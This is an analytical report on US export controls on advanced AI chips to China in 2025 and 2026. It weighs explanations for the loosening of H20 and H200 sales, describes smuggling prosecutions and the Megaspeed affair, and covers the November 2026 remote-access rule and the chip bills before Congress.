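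Kessler's stated reason in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) was that selling the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Lutnick had made the same argument less formally the previous July.

### Why no mandate became law

The Chip Security Act lost no recorded vote in 2025, but the House Foreign Affairs Committee did not approve a version until March 2026. In the meantime, the chip industry's trade groups questioned whether the bill was feasible, and Nvidia campaigned against "backdoors".

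The annual defence bill was the obvious way to pass a mandate for location checks. Kraus points out that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has come in that bill. But the Senate's version included Banks's measure, which concerned which customers could buy chips first and did not survive. Neither that measure nor the SAFE Chips Act would have required location checks on exported chips, though Cotton sponsored both the SAFE Chips Act and the Chip Security Act. For much of the autumn, supporters of tighter controls in Congress were fighting the White House over chip sales.

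The administration could also have acted without Congress. BIS issued the January rule under its existing powers, with immediate effect and no public comment period. It could have tried to make a location check a condition of the H200 licences, which might have shown whether a chip was still near its approved buyer's data centre. Chips going to Malaysia had no licence that BIS could add a condition to, so it would have needed a broader rule. The administration had decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule that would have required licences worldwide.

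The table sets out the decisions by which of the three questions each one answered.

| Decision | Question | What changed | Main reason given | Diversion among the reasons? | Reading it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April: H20 licence requirement | Sales | H20 sales to China stopped | Risk of use in a Chinese supercomputer | Yes | Enforcement |
| May: Diffusion Rule dropped | Sales, mostly outside China | Worldwide licensing never began | Burden on companies, harm to diplomacy | No | Loosening |
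| May: guidance to exporters | Policing | Warnings under existing law | Protecting supply chains | Yes | Enforcement |
| July: H20 reversal | Sales | Officials began granting licences | Competing with Huawei; trade deal | No | Loosening |
| July: AI Action Plan | Policing and checks | Recommendations only | Keeping computing power from adversaries | Yes | Enforcement, without a mandate |
| August: 15 percent of revenue | Sales | An expected payment, with no regulation | Payment for a "release" | No | Neither |
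| December: GAIN AI Act dropped | Sales | Nothing; existing rules stayed | Protecting American sales abroad | No | Loosening |
| 8 December: H200 approved | Sales | Promise of licences, with a 25 percent fee | Jobs, tax revenue, competing with Huawei | No | Loosening |
| 8 December: Operation Gatekeeper | Policing | Charges and guilty pleas under existing law | Protecting America's technological edge | Yes | Enforcement |
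| January 2026: H200 rule | Sales | Case-by-case review with conditions | Strengthening American technology | Only of factory capacity | Loosening, with safeguards |

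## What decided the outcome in 2025

Evidence of chip smuggling grew throughout 2025, yet the Trump administration ended the year by agreeing to sell China better chips. It also went on prosecuting smugglers, and Congress passed no requirement for location checks. Six explanations compete:

1. The evidence of diversion was too weak or too disputed to move anyone.
2. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, could speak to the president directly.
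3. Advisers such as David Sacks already wanted to sell.
4. Chip sales were something to trade with Beijing, particularly for rare earths.
5. The government wanted the money.
6. The president can license sales alone, but a lasting mandate for location checks needs Congress.

If one of these explanations is right, there should be evidence for it in the dates, the documents or participants' accounts. Some of the explanations would leave the same evidence, so the public record can't distinguish between them.

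### How one event can support opposite policies

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments change policy when a problem has officials' attention at the same time as a worked-out proposal is available and leaders want to act. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, who work on Kingdon's theory, say it is meant for cases where people can think about the same problem in more than one way.

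By the summer of 2025, supporters of stricter enforcement could point to a problem, chip smuggling, that the press reported on regularly. They also had a proposal, the Chip Security Act, but not the president's support. Supporters of looser controls could point to Huawei's growth and had a simple proposal, to grant the licences. From July, the president agreed with them. Kingdon's scheme identifies what the first group lacked, but it does not explain why the president sided with the second.

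Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which push a problem onto the agenda. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) gives his definition. A focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, it does harm or reveals possible harm to a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time.

Smuggling meets few of these conditions. It went on for years, and officials often knew about it long before the public did. BIS agents detained one of Alan Hao Hsu's shipments in February 2025, but the case stayed secret until December. DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025 fits them much better, because investors, senators and the public heard about it within days. In February, Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for controls on the H20.

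Even a dramatic event may change little. Birkland's *After Disaster* contrasts the Exxon Valdez oil spill, which ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill law, with the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, which had less concrete results because its effects were intangible and the politics were already polarised. Chip smuggling is more like Three Mile Island, because its effects are hard to see and most people who followed the subject had already taken sides.

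In *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell describe the arguments after a crisis as contests over what it means, and they identify three positions. On smuggling, Huang took the first, that nothing much has happened. Senator Tom Cotton took the second, that the crisis threatens a good policy, which needs defending. The third, that the crisis exposes a bad policy, appeared in the UnHerd commentary.

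People argued over DeepSeek in the same way. Some thought its model discredited the idea of holding China back by limiting chips, according to Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the July decision on the H20. Others concluded that the controls should also cover the H20, because it is good at running finished models for large numbers of users. In December John Moolenaar, writing for the House Select Committee on the CCP, cited smuggling as a sign that the controls were working. He told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that DeepSeek was "now forced to rely on smuggled Nvidia chips".

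### The H20 in April and July

The same administration made opposite decisions about the same chip three months apart, so it is worth asking what had changed in between.

Officials had been preparing restrictions on the H20 for months when Huang attended a $1 million-a-seat dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, on 4 April. On 9 April Feng and Allyn (2025) reported in *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* that the White House had put the plan on hold. They cited two unnamed sources, one of whom said the change followed a promise from Nvidia to invest in American data centres.

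But that same day the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence. Nvidia made this public on 15 April. A letter with the same date, on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2025), still protested against the pause. Either the pause lasted only a few days, or the two sources did not know what other officials were doing.

On 14 April officials told Nvidia that the licence requirement would stay in place indefinitely, according to Fidelity. Huang met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and on 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

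| Factor | Early April | Mid-July | Where the change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of diversion | Singapore charges, press investigations | More reports, including an official's claim about DeepSeek | Tighter rules |
| BIS's estimate of Huawei's output | Not yet given to Congress | At most 200,000 chips a year | Tighter rules |
| Rare earths | China had just restricted exports of seven | Shortages had halted some American production; China had agreed to resume exports | Looser rules |
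| Tariffs | US rate on Chinese goods rising to 125 percent | Truce, with much lower rates | Looser rules |
| Huang's access to Trump | Dinner five days before the decision | Meeting four days before the announcement | No change |
| Sacks's post | White House adviser | White House adviser | No change |
| Payment to the government | None | None announced | No change |
| Legal powers | President can act alone | President can act alone | No change |

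A factor that was the same in both months can't by itself explain why the decision changed. The news about diversion did change, but it should have made officials more cautious. On 23 June Reuters reported an American official's claim that DeepSeek had evaded the export controls and was helping China's military. On 8 July Bloomberg reported that Chinese companies wanted 115,000 Nvidia chips for data centres in the desert. The Senate Banking Committee later cited both articles in a letter accusing the Commerce Department of weakening the controls.

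The Financial Times published its finding of $1 billion in smuggled chips on 24 July, ten days after Nvidia's announcement. The report came too late to affect the promise of licences, but officials were only then starting to review the applications, and they still issued the first licences in early August.

The official view of Huawei did not shift towards loosening the controls either. In a July letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP used Kessler's June estimate of Huawei's output to argue that blocking H20 sales to China would probably not push Chinese buyers to domestic chips. Lutnick, Kessler's superior, defended the sales by saying China could build its own chips.

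Trade relations changed far more. American manufacturers had begun to shut down operations for lack of rare earths, according to CSIS's *Trump Strikes a Deal to Restore Rare Earths Access*, and on 11 June the two governments agreed in London on a framework for China to resume exports. Huang had also spent the three months trying to persuade people, and he may have changed some minds, though no specific date marks the change.

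### Whether the evidence was too weak

Weak evidence of smuggling did not decide the outcome, and better evidence would not have slowed officials down. Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, did play down smuggling in June, but the reasons Lutnick gave in July and Trump gave in December for loosening sales did not depend on whether the reports of smuggling were true.

By December, the government's own prosecutors were presenting evidence of smuggling, so the government could hardly call that evidence weak. The prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case involving the H200 and other chips, on the day Trump approved H200 sales to China. Reuters reported in *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* that Senator Warren asked on the Senate floor whether Trump would "muzzle his own Justice Department".

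Trump may have decided before he knew much about the case. BIS then had just over five weeks to write the rule for H200 sales. During that time, according to Nellis, Moolenaar asked Lutnick for a briefing on the evidence behind the decision. Moolenaar also cited DeepSeek's smuggled chips in his letter. BIS put conditions on the buyers but still allowed the sales.

Doubts about the evidence better explain why Congress passed no mandate. A letter from the Office of Rep. Amo cites the wide CNAS range for 2024 without choosing a figure within it. Members of Congress have a strong reason to impose a new duty on an entire industry if they believe the high end of that range, but little reason if they believe the low end. Even so, Rhodium Group observed that reports of large-scale smuggling had won the Chip Security Act support in both parties. The reports seem to have helped the bill advance, but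 it did not pass that year. There is little sign that they affected what the White House let Nvidia sell.

### What Huang's access achieved

If Huang's access mattered, decisions should have followed his meetings, and Nvidia should have won even against other powerful companies.

The timing is consistent with Huang's lobbying having influenced Trump's decisions. Nvidia announced the return of the H20 four days after Huang's July meeting with Trump. On 3 December Huang met privately with Trump and a group of Republican senators, and Trump approved the H200 five days later. Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told reporters after the senators' meeting that Nvidia would "love to some time be able to compete in China again" but recognised that export controls mattered, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia also prevailed over Microsoft and Amazon on the GAIN AI Act, which both companies had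 supported.

However, Huang met powerful people in Washington so often that some decisions were bound to come soon after a meeting. A New York Times article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang Persuaded Trump to Sell A.I. Chips to China*, describes him travelling with Trump, testifying to Congress and courting allies in the White House. If he saw the president every two weeks, a decision on a random date would fall within five days after a meeting about a third of the time. Officials may also have arranged meetings because a decision was near.

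The Mar-a-Lago dinner is the best evidence against this explanation. Huang had access and reportedly offered investment, but the government restricted his company's chip within five days, so any benefit from the dinner was brief. In June Huang said that Nvidia's forecasts would no longer include China (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*).

Huang denied having swayed the president in July, saying "I don't think I changed his mind" (Windows Central's *I don't think I changed his mind* (2025)). He may be right, but he had good reason to say so either way, because claiming credit would probably have displeased the president.

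In a December letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators who objected to the H200 sales cited news that Huang had joined other technology leaders in paying for Trump's White House ballroom. The trade groups that questioned the Chip Security Act in July also called its tracking requirements "burdensome", according to Transformer. The industry worked hard for its position, but nobody has published a record of what Huang and Trump said to each other, so it isn't known whether Trump would have decided differently without their meetings.

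### Advisers who wanted to sell

Sacks wanted to sell China older chips and withhold the best ones. Policy matched both parts of his position, as would be expected if his views decided the outcome. The H20 and H200 went on sale, and Blackwell stayed banned. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted "toward prioritising US chip firms' market share".

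But Sacks was already in the White House when the government restricted the H20 in April, and other officials were still ruling out a reversal in June. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, suggested that month that some chip controls might ease but quickly excluded the H20, according to Wccftech. Lutnick said around the same time that the United States would not give China its best chips. If Sacks won the argument, he did so between then and mid-July, and no participant has described how.

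Sacks's influence may be easier to see in Congress. Rhodium Group reported in July that he favoured physical audits of exported chips and that amendments to the Chip Security Act were moving toward them. The later House texts allowed audits in place of timed signals. But the trade groups' objections to tracking could have led to the same amendments.

Huang's influence and the advisers' own beliefs are even harder to tell apart. Lutnick and Sacks talked about Huawei, market share and the American technology stack, but either explanation would account for that. According to the New York Times, the White House allies whom Huang courted had already been quietly supporting global business. He could have persuaded them or only strengthened people who already agreed with him.

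Cases where Huang and Sacks disagreed could help show whether Huang or the advisers had more influence. The main one is Blackwell, since Huang objected to limits on American technology in general, while Sacks did not want to sell China the best chips. The continued ban on Blackwell is therefore some evidence that the advisers had more influence, but it is only one case, and Trump had suggested in August that he might allow a weakened version.

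### Chips for rare earths

If the H20 was part of a bargain over rare earths, it should appear in the terms, and officials should have linked the two before the announcement as well as after it. Their public statements instead changed abruptly in July:

- **9 June.** Hassett said he expected "any export controls from the U.S. will be eased" once China agreed to release rare earths (Export Compliance Daily (2025)). It was after this that he excluded the H20.
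- **11 June.** Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a Senate subcommittee that there was "no quid pro quo in terms of chips for rare earths" (Export Compliance Daily's *US Not Easing Chip Export Controls to Get China's Critical Minerals* (2025)).
- **12 June.** A congressman asked Kessler whether he had approved any controls to gain leverage in the trade talks. Kessler answered under oath that BIS based its controls on national security and foreign policy.
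- **27 June.** Lutnick described the American measures that would end once rare earths began to flow. Fortune (2025) listed curbs on exports such as ethane and chip software, without the H20.
- **15 July.** Lutnick said that Washington had told China "in the magnets deal" that it would start selling the H20 again (NTD's *Nvidia's AI Chip Sales to China Tied to Rare Earths Trade Talks* (2025)).

By July, Bessent was also calling the H20 restriction a "negotiating chip." Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) told Lutnick that this contradicted Kessler's sworn testimony.

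American negotiators may have promised China the H20 in London and Bessent may have misled the Senate, or officials may have thought of the trade justification later. Two people briefed on the London talks told Reuters that the truce had left the American curbs on AI chips in place, and that Beijing had not agreed to release some magnets that military suppliers needed (Pakistan Today's *US-China trade truce leaves military-use rare earth issue unresolved*). Their account counts against a promise in London, but negotiators could still have made one between then and 14 July.

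The claim that the April restriction was a bargaining tool from the start is weaker. Officials had worked on it for months, and senators had asked for it in February, before the tariff war reached its height. Rhodium Group also notes that nobody in the administration called it one until July. The trade war may still have determined its timing, because the restriction came on the day Trump raised tariffs to 125 percent.

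Trade pressure explains the December decision on the H200 less well. Trump told President Xi about it, but his announcement named nothing that China would do in return. Beijing had been asking for high-bandwidth memory, and it had discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20 once they could. Still, the earlier bargaining may have made later concessions easier. In June, Geoffrey Gertz of CNAS, a former National Security Council official, wrote that Washington had "opened the door to negotiating away export controls" by putting chip-design software into the talks. He expected China and other countries to keep pushing.

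The roles of trade and persuasion in the July reversal remain hard to separate. Both explanations fit its timing, and one could have reinforced the other. A president who wanted rare earths and had just heard from Huang that H20 sales would also help Nvidia had two reasons to allow them.

### The government's share

Bernstein Research expected Nvidia to sell more than $15 billion worth of H20 chips by the end of 2025, and AMD to sell about $800 million of its equivalent (DealBook's *A tax, or a payoff?* (2025)). The government's 15 percent share of that $15.8 billion would have been about $2.4 billion, enough to cover about three hours of federal spending, which is around $7 trillion a year.

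The administration promised the licences in mid-July, and Trump confirmed the 15 percent only on 11 August, so the money could not have caused the reversal unless the two sides already had a private understanding. It may have affected when BIS issued the licences, since the first ones came in early August, shortly before Trump's confirmation. But processing the applications could have taken that long anyway.

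Bessent called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked "why not expand it?" to other industries, according to Fortune (2025), which suggests that the administration liked it for its own sake. This helps explain why the administration charged for permission, but not why it was willing to give it at all. A critic quoted by KION argued that if the security risk was small or manageable, the government should "expect nothing in return".

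Revenue is a more plausible motive for the December decision, because Trump announced the 25 percent share and the H200 approval together and listed taxpayers among those who would gain. But by then officials knew that the H20 had brought in almost nothing. In 2026, months after BIS had opened the way for the H200, a senator asked Lutnick about exports of top-quality chips to China, and he replied, "They have not bought any as of today" (Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn't sending China 'best chips' despite Chinese demand*). The administration still kept the offer open, though it might have withdrawn it if money had been the main purpose.

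### Who can act alone

BIS imposed the April restriction without first publishing a rule, through an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export needs a licence. Rhodium Group noted in July that the government had still not issued a final rule to back the letter up. Officials only had to start approving licence applications to reverse the policy.

The rules favour whatever the president wants, whether that is loosening or tightening controls. He used the same power to stop H20 sales in April and to restart them in July. Congress can override him by passing a law, but if he vetoes it, supporters need a two-thirds vote in both chambers. That made the annual defence bill an attractive place for chip export provisions, since presidents usually want to sign it, but the White House could still press Congress to remove any it disliked, as it did with the GAIN AI Act.

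The explanation correctly predicts that sales policy would change quickly and that bills to restrict sales would stall. Prosecutions could continue because they needed no new law. The explanation accounts less well for the lack of location checks, which BIS could have tried to impose by rule. BIS may have had too few staff to do so. Feng and Allyn reported that senior staff had left BIS in February and that the shortage was delaying work on the H20. But BIS produced its detailed H200 rule in just over five weeks when the president wanted one.

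Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, told Transformer that location verification makes sense only if Washington cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. The White House's priorities explain the outcome better than the rules do. A White House that wanted location checks and opposed chip sales could have used the same powers to produce nearly the opposite outcome.

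### The administration's own account

The administration's account is that controlled sales serve American interests and that it never stopped enforcing the law. Parts of this are convincing.

Rhodium Group describes the policy on sales as a "sliding scale", on which Washington permits better chips as Huawei's improve. The Biden administration had aimed to freeze China's access. Even Moolenaar, one of the sharpest critics of the H20 decision, proposed a version of the sliding scale. He wanted Commerce to set the limit at a "slight technical improvement" on Chinese chips, according to The Hill's *Top Republican on House China panel questions reversal of Nvidia chip curbs*. People could disagree honestly about whether the H20 met that standard, because it had better memory than Huawei's chips but less processing power.

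Selling the H200 is much harder to justify this way, because Huawei had nothing as good. Rhodium Group also points out that the sliding scale would give Beijing another reason to support its own chipmakers, since each advance they make would lead Washington to sell China better American chips.

The administration did enforce the export controls. Prosecutors announced three cases in the second half of the year, and the White House did not stop them even when one embarrassed it. In July, BIS was also drafting measures against Chinese industry, including a rule to cover companies at least half owned by firms on its Entity List. Rhodium Group concludes that the administration lacked a well-coordinated technology policy and was pursuing containment and dealmaking in parallel. That would explain the two announcements on 8 December without assuming a hidden plan. The White House was making deals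 while prosecutors and BIS agents finished cases that had begun long before.

The administration also later asked for more enforcement money. In July 2026, Kessler defended a request to raise BIS's budget by $215 million and said the bureau's enforcement unit was overburdened, according to Legis1.

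## How the Megaspeed affair moved policy in 2026

In November 2026 the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips, became a scandal. Jensen Huang resigned over it and was out of his job for eleven days. Four days after he resigned, the US government restricted remote access and began requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. Earlier smuggling reports and prosecutions had not led to such broad restrictions since President Trump took office. But Congress, and probably the administration, had been working on tighter controls well before the scandal, so judging the scandal's effect depends on the order of events.

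### From January to October

BIS loosened controls on 15 January 2026 by opening the way for H200 sales to China. The evidence of smuggling became much stronger two months later, when prosecutors charged people associated with Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, over the alleged dummy servers. A contractor has since pleaded guilty, according to China Economic Review.

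Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate in April, seven months before the scandal. The estimate showed that the Super Micro and Megaspeed cases were far larger than all the other known cases.

Congress did more with this evidence than it had in 2025. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to approve the Chip Security Act, the bill to track exported chips. BIS issued further guidance in May. In July the Chip Security Act and two other bills were added to the annual defence bill, the NDAA.

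Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would write the ban on selling Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, according to McGuire's *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026). The MATCH Act would tighten the controls on chipmaking machinery. It would ban all exports to China of immersion lithography machines from ASML, the Dutch company that leads that market. They are the most sophisticated chipmaking machines China can still buy.

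The AI Overwatch Act is narrower than the SAFE Chips Act that senators proposed in December 2025. The earlier bill would have blocked sales of any chip better than the H20 for 30 months. McGuire says the newer one protects only the ban on Blackwell chips, which Trump kept when he approved the H200. The MATCH Act's limits on chipmaking tools are compatible with selling chips to China, and some people who favour such sales, including the CSIS analyst James Lewis, also want to keep the tools out.

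The chip industry lobbied against the bills, but AI was still among the main subjects of both chambers' defence proposals by August, according to The Star's *China competition looms large in 2027 US defence bill* (2026). Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill by mid-October.

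The New York Times published its report about Megaspeed and espionage two weeks later, so the evidence of smuggling had helped the bills advance without a scandal. But the evidence had not stopped the sales, since Nvidia was shipping H200s to China under licence that same autumn.

### How Megaspeed bought its chips

Megaspeed changed hands in November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended its licence requirement to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world, according to New York Times reporting that McGuire cites. Ownership passed from a holding company belonging to the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang to a newly created Singapore company. Four days later, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider.

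At the time, Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running a cloud business. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Those assets would have paid for about 1,000 chips at about $31,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case.

Megaspeed then won a large commitment from Alibaba, the Chinese internet group, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. At about $31,000 each, $2 billion would buy roughly 65,000 chips. Suppliers shipped Megaspeed's chips without a licence because it was, on paper, a Singapore company.

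Press reports tend to run together several things that Megaspeed may have done, although the law treated them differently.

| What Megaspeed may have done | Did it need a licence in 2024? | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Bought chips while secretly belonging to a Chinese parent | Yes, if the seller knew | Ownership and bank records |
| Sent chips into China | Yes | A count of the chips, or a location check |
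| Rented chips outside China to Alibaba | No general requirement | The company's customer records |

Renting to Alibaba could explain why a new company needed so many chips, even if none of them left their data centres. But if Megaspeed had a hidden Chinese parent, the sales could have been illegal even if every chip stayed where it was. Only the second row of the table describes smuggling into China.

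### What Nvidia and the government knew

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce and Justice departments released details of their open investigation into Megaspeed, an unusual step. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Commerce began investigating the company in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. The same month, American agents and Singaporean officers inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

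Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence" of diversion that same May. The departments did not give the day of their request, so it may have arrived after he spoke. But by the end of June, Nvidia had enough doubts about a large customer to stop supplying it.

A "no sell" list stops Nvidia's own sales but does little to prevent resale. Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. McGuire suspects some came from Aivres, which had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. Aivres is the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. The export controls do not prohibit selling chips to Chinese firms inside the United States, so Nvidia's customers could supply Aivres without a licence.

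Bloomberg raised questions about Megaspeed's operations in December 2025. Megaspeed replied on 23 December that there was "no evidence" it had broken the rules, and threatened to sue. It said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it several times over six months and found nothing illegal, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). The article also quotes Nvidia as saying the claims had been "thoroughly investigated and debunked last year".

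The American departments have not confirmed that account. Their statement does not mention a clean result from the June inspection, and a criminal investigation followed. Smugglers had also passed inspections elsewhere, so even a clean result would not establish how many chips Megaspeed had resold.

### What remains unproven

By early December 2026, nobody had published a count of the chips that went through Megaspeed or of those that reached China. McGuire considers that number the most important thing for the congressional hearings to establish, and writes that Jensen Huang "could not, or would not" provide it. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its processors, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be more informative than another inspection if the firm compares the serial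 numbers with suppliers' records, because that would show which chips are missing.

Singapore police are investigating Megaspeed and six people over suspected false declarations about server purchases. The Straits Times reports that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang committed such offences but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information about her role. Singapore has barred her from returning. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025 and that its business is lawful.

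A separate allegation turned the case into a scandal. On 29 October 2026 the New York Times reported that American intelligence agencies believed Alice Huang was passing information to Beijing. It also reported that investigators watching her over chip smuggling had discovered her close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Reuters could not verify the espionage claims. Two of its sources said she had probably shared information without being a trained spy, and Beijing denies that she is a spy.

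Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair and resigned on 12 November. He later told senators that he had never given the woman confidential information. *'I can't wait to get back to work'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 23 November that Nvidia's board had voted unanimously to bring him back. The board said that information from the US government had made it confident he was not a security risk.

### The rule of 16 November

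The new rule came out between his resignation and his return. It applies to chips shipped to Singapore and to data centres anywhere that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, so it covers both ways Megaspeed may have served Chinese customers.

Morrison Foerster explains where "significant" begins. BIS rates each chip by its total processing performance, which combines the number of operations a second with the length of the numbers the chip handles. The licence requirement applies when the chips serving such customers add up to more than 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

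$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760 \text{ H200s}$$

DeepSeek trained V3, the model from which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, which would be about 2.7 times the limit. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough computing power for experiments, but not enough to repeat that training run at the same speed. Operators can't avoid the limit by dividing the work among several sites, because the rule adds together data centres that share resources over a network.

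Data centres that were already above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions and tougher licensing. Singapore, where Megaspeed has its headquarters, has agreed to keep discussing the case with Washington.

If the rule had existed in 2023, Megaspeed's suppliers would have needed a licence regardless of who its real owner was, and its deal with Alibaba would probably have triggered the remote-access requirement too. Nvidia's customers could still have sold chips to Aivres inside the United States, but Aivres would have needed permission to export them to Singapore.

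Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), calls it "long-awaited". Eighteen months earlier, BIS had promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, and a bill on remote access had already passed the House. Morrison Foerster says lawyers had generally expected some of the changes but not others.

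The size of the November rule also suggests that officials started writing it before the scandal. BIS took just over five weeks to write the H200 rule, which amended three parts of the export regulations. The November rule amends ten parts and came out 18 days after the New York Times report. Officials could have added to an existing draft or brought forward its release in that time, but they are unlikely to have written the whole rule.

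The rule's contents were less unusual than its attribution to the Treasury and the National Security Council. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in Stan (2026), *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." Perhaps the White House no longer trusted the Commerce Department to tighten the controls, or perhaps Commerce wanted companies to blame the other agencies. Neither department has explained the attribution.

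### Jensen Huang before the Senate

On 3 December Jensen Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. According to McGuire, Huang said he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be taking some of Nvidia's chips to China. In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he conceded that "no company alone can stop smuggling". Nvidia had spent much of 2025 arguing that there was little smuggling.

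He admitted less about Megaspeed, writing that he had not believed the company was diverting chips and that he wanted "to get to the bottom of this". He also wrote that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. When senators asked about chips that reached Megaspeed through other buyers, he said he could not be held accountable for his customers' sales.

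US export rules count a seller's awareness of a high probability of a violation as knowledge, and officials can infer that awareness if the seller deliberately avoids finding out. In November 2023, Megaspeed, a nearly penniless cloud company, changed owners three weeks after a new restriction, which might have prompted a careful seller to ask who was behind it. McGuire, who has long argued for tighter controls, calls the affair "a massive compliance failure" whether or not Nvidia knew.

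The committee's senior members took the hearing as evidence against Nvidia. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, told the company to preserve all its records on the matter. Elizabeth Warren, its top Democrat, accused Jensen Huang of lying to the public and investors to justify sales to China, and asked "why our government let him do that", according to Hendrix. Her question was also aimed at the administration, which had approved H200 sales to China.

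Nvidia had tried to address concerns before the hearing. It required cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking software and created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president for global intelligence, and its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. The tracking requirement would have covered Megaspeed and might have exposed chips moved to China, but it would not have uncovered a hidden owner.

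Nvidia also said that it would apply the remote-access rules worldwide and supported writing them into law. It said it trusted Congress to decide with the administration which chips may go to "countries of concern" and how many. In 2025 it had opposed the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have let Congress put American buyers first. The new rules also burden Nvidia's partners. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives the example of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that had set up its Asian hub in Malaysia earlier in the year.

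### The defence bill in December

Scott agreed to attach the three chip bills to the defence bill. He chairs the committee responsible for export controls, which gives him a good deal of say over whether such provisions stay in. McGuire wrote on 5 December that Congress was likely to pass three export-control measures by the end of the year, including the AI Overwatch and MATCH acts.

The three bills were not yet law, and negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at the same stage a year earlier, even though the Senate had passed it. The 42–0 committee vote for the Chip Security Act was therefore a weaker guarantee than it seemed. The president could still ask for the three bills to be removed from the defence bill, or sign it with them included because he wanted the rest of it.

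The June House text of the Chip Security Act lets the Commerce Department accept periodic audits in place of timed signals, so the act might require only the kind of inspections that Megaspeed says it passed.

### What the supporters of sales kept

After the November rule, exporters could still apply for a licence to sell H200 chips lawfully to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security lists four sets of changes, on remote access, the five countries, chip factories and the repeal of the Diffusion Rule, and none of them withdraws the January policy of reviewing H200 applications case by case. Nvidia said on 17 November, however, that its shipments had stopped.

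American cloud companies also benefited from the rule. They can send chips to their own data centres in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence if the exporter files monthly reports, while local competitors must wait for permission. This fits the administration's wish for other countries to use American AI systems. The formal repeal of the Diffusion Rule removed the legal basis for licensing chip exports to every country.

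John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House select committee on China, overlooked the H200 when he welcomed the rule. "Our most advanced AI chips are simply not for sale to our foremost enemy," he said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). That was true of Blackwell chips, but Washington was still willing to sell China the H200, which was better than anything Huawei made.

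Huang still argued for chip exports, but more modestly. He told the Senate that America is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and that Americans should get the best chips first and in greater numbers. His written statement did not repeat his claim that the controls had failed, and it did not mention Huawei. However, the argument that keeping Nvidia out of China strengthens Huawei does not depend on whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

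### What made the difference in November

The scandal brought hardly any new evidence about the volume of smuggling. Epoch AI had already counted Megaspeed among its largest cases in April, and the hearings produced no better figure. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) gave the public new information about who was getting the chips, but it appeared three days after the government released its rule.

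Bloomberg's naming of Megaspeed in December 2025 also did not stop BIS from relaxing its policy on the H200. The change came 23 days after the company's denial, when government investigators had already been looking into Megaspeed for about a year.

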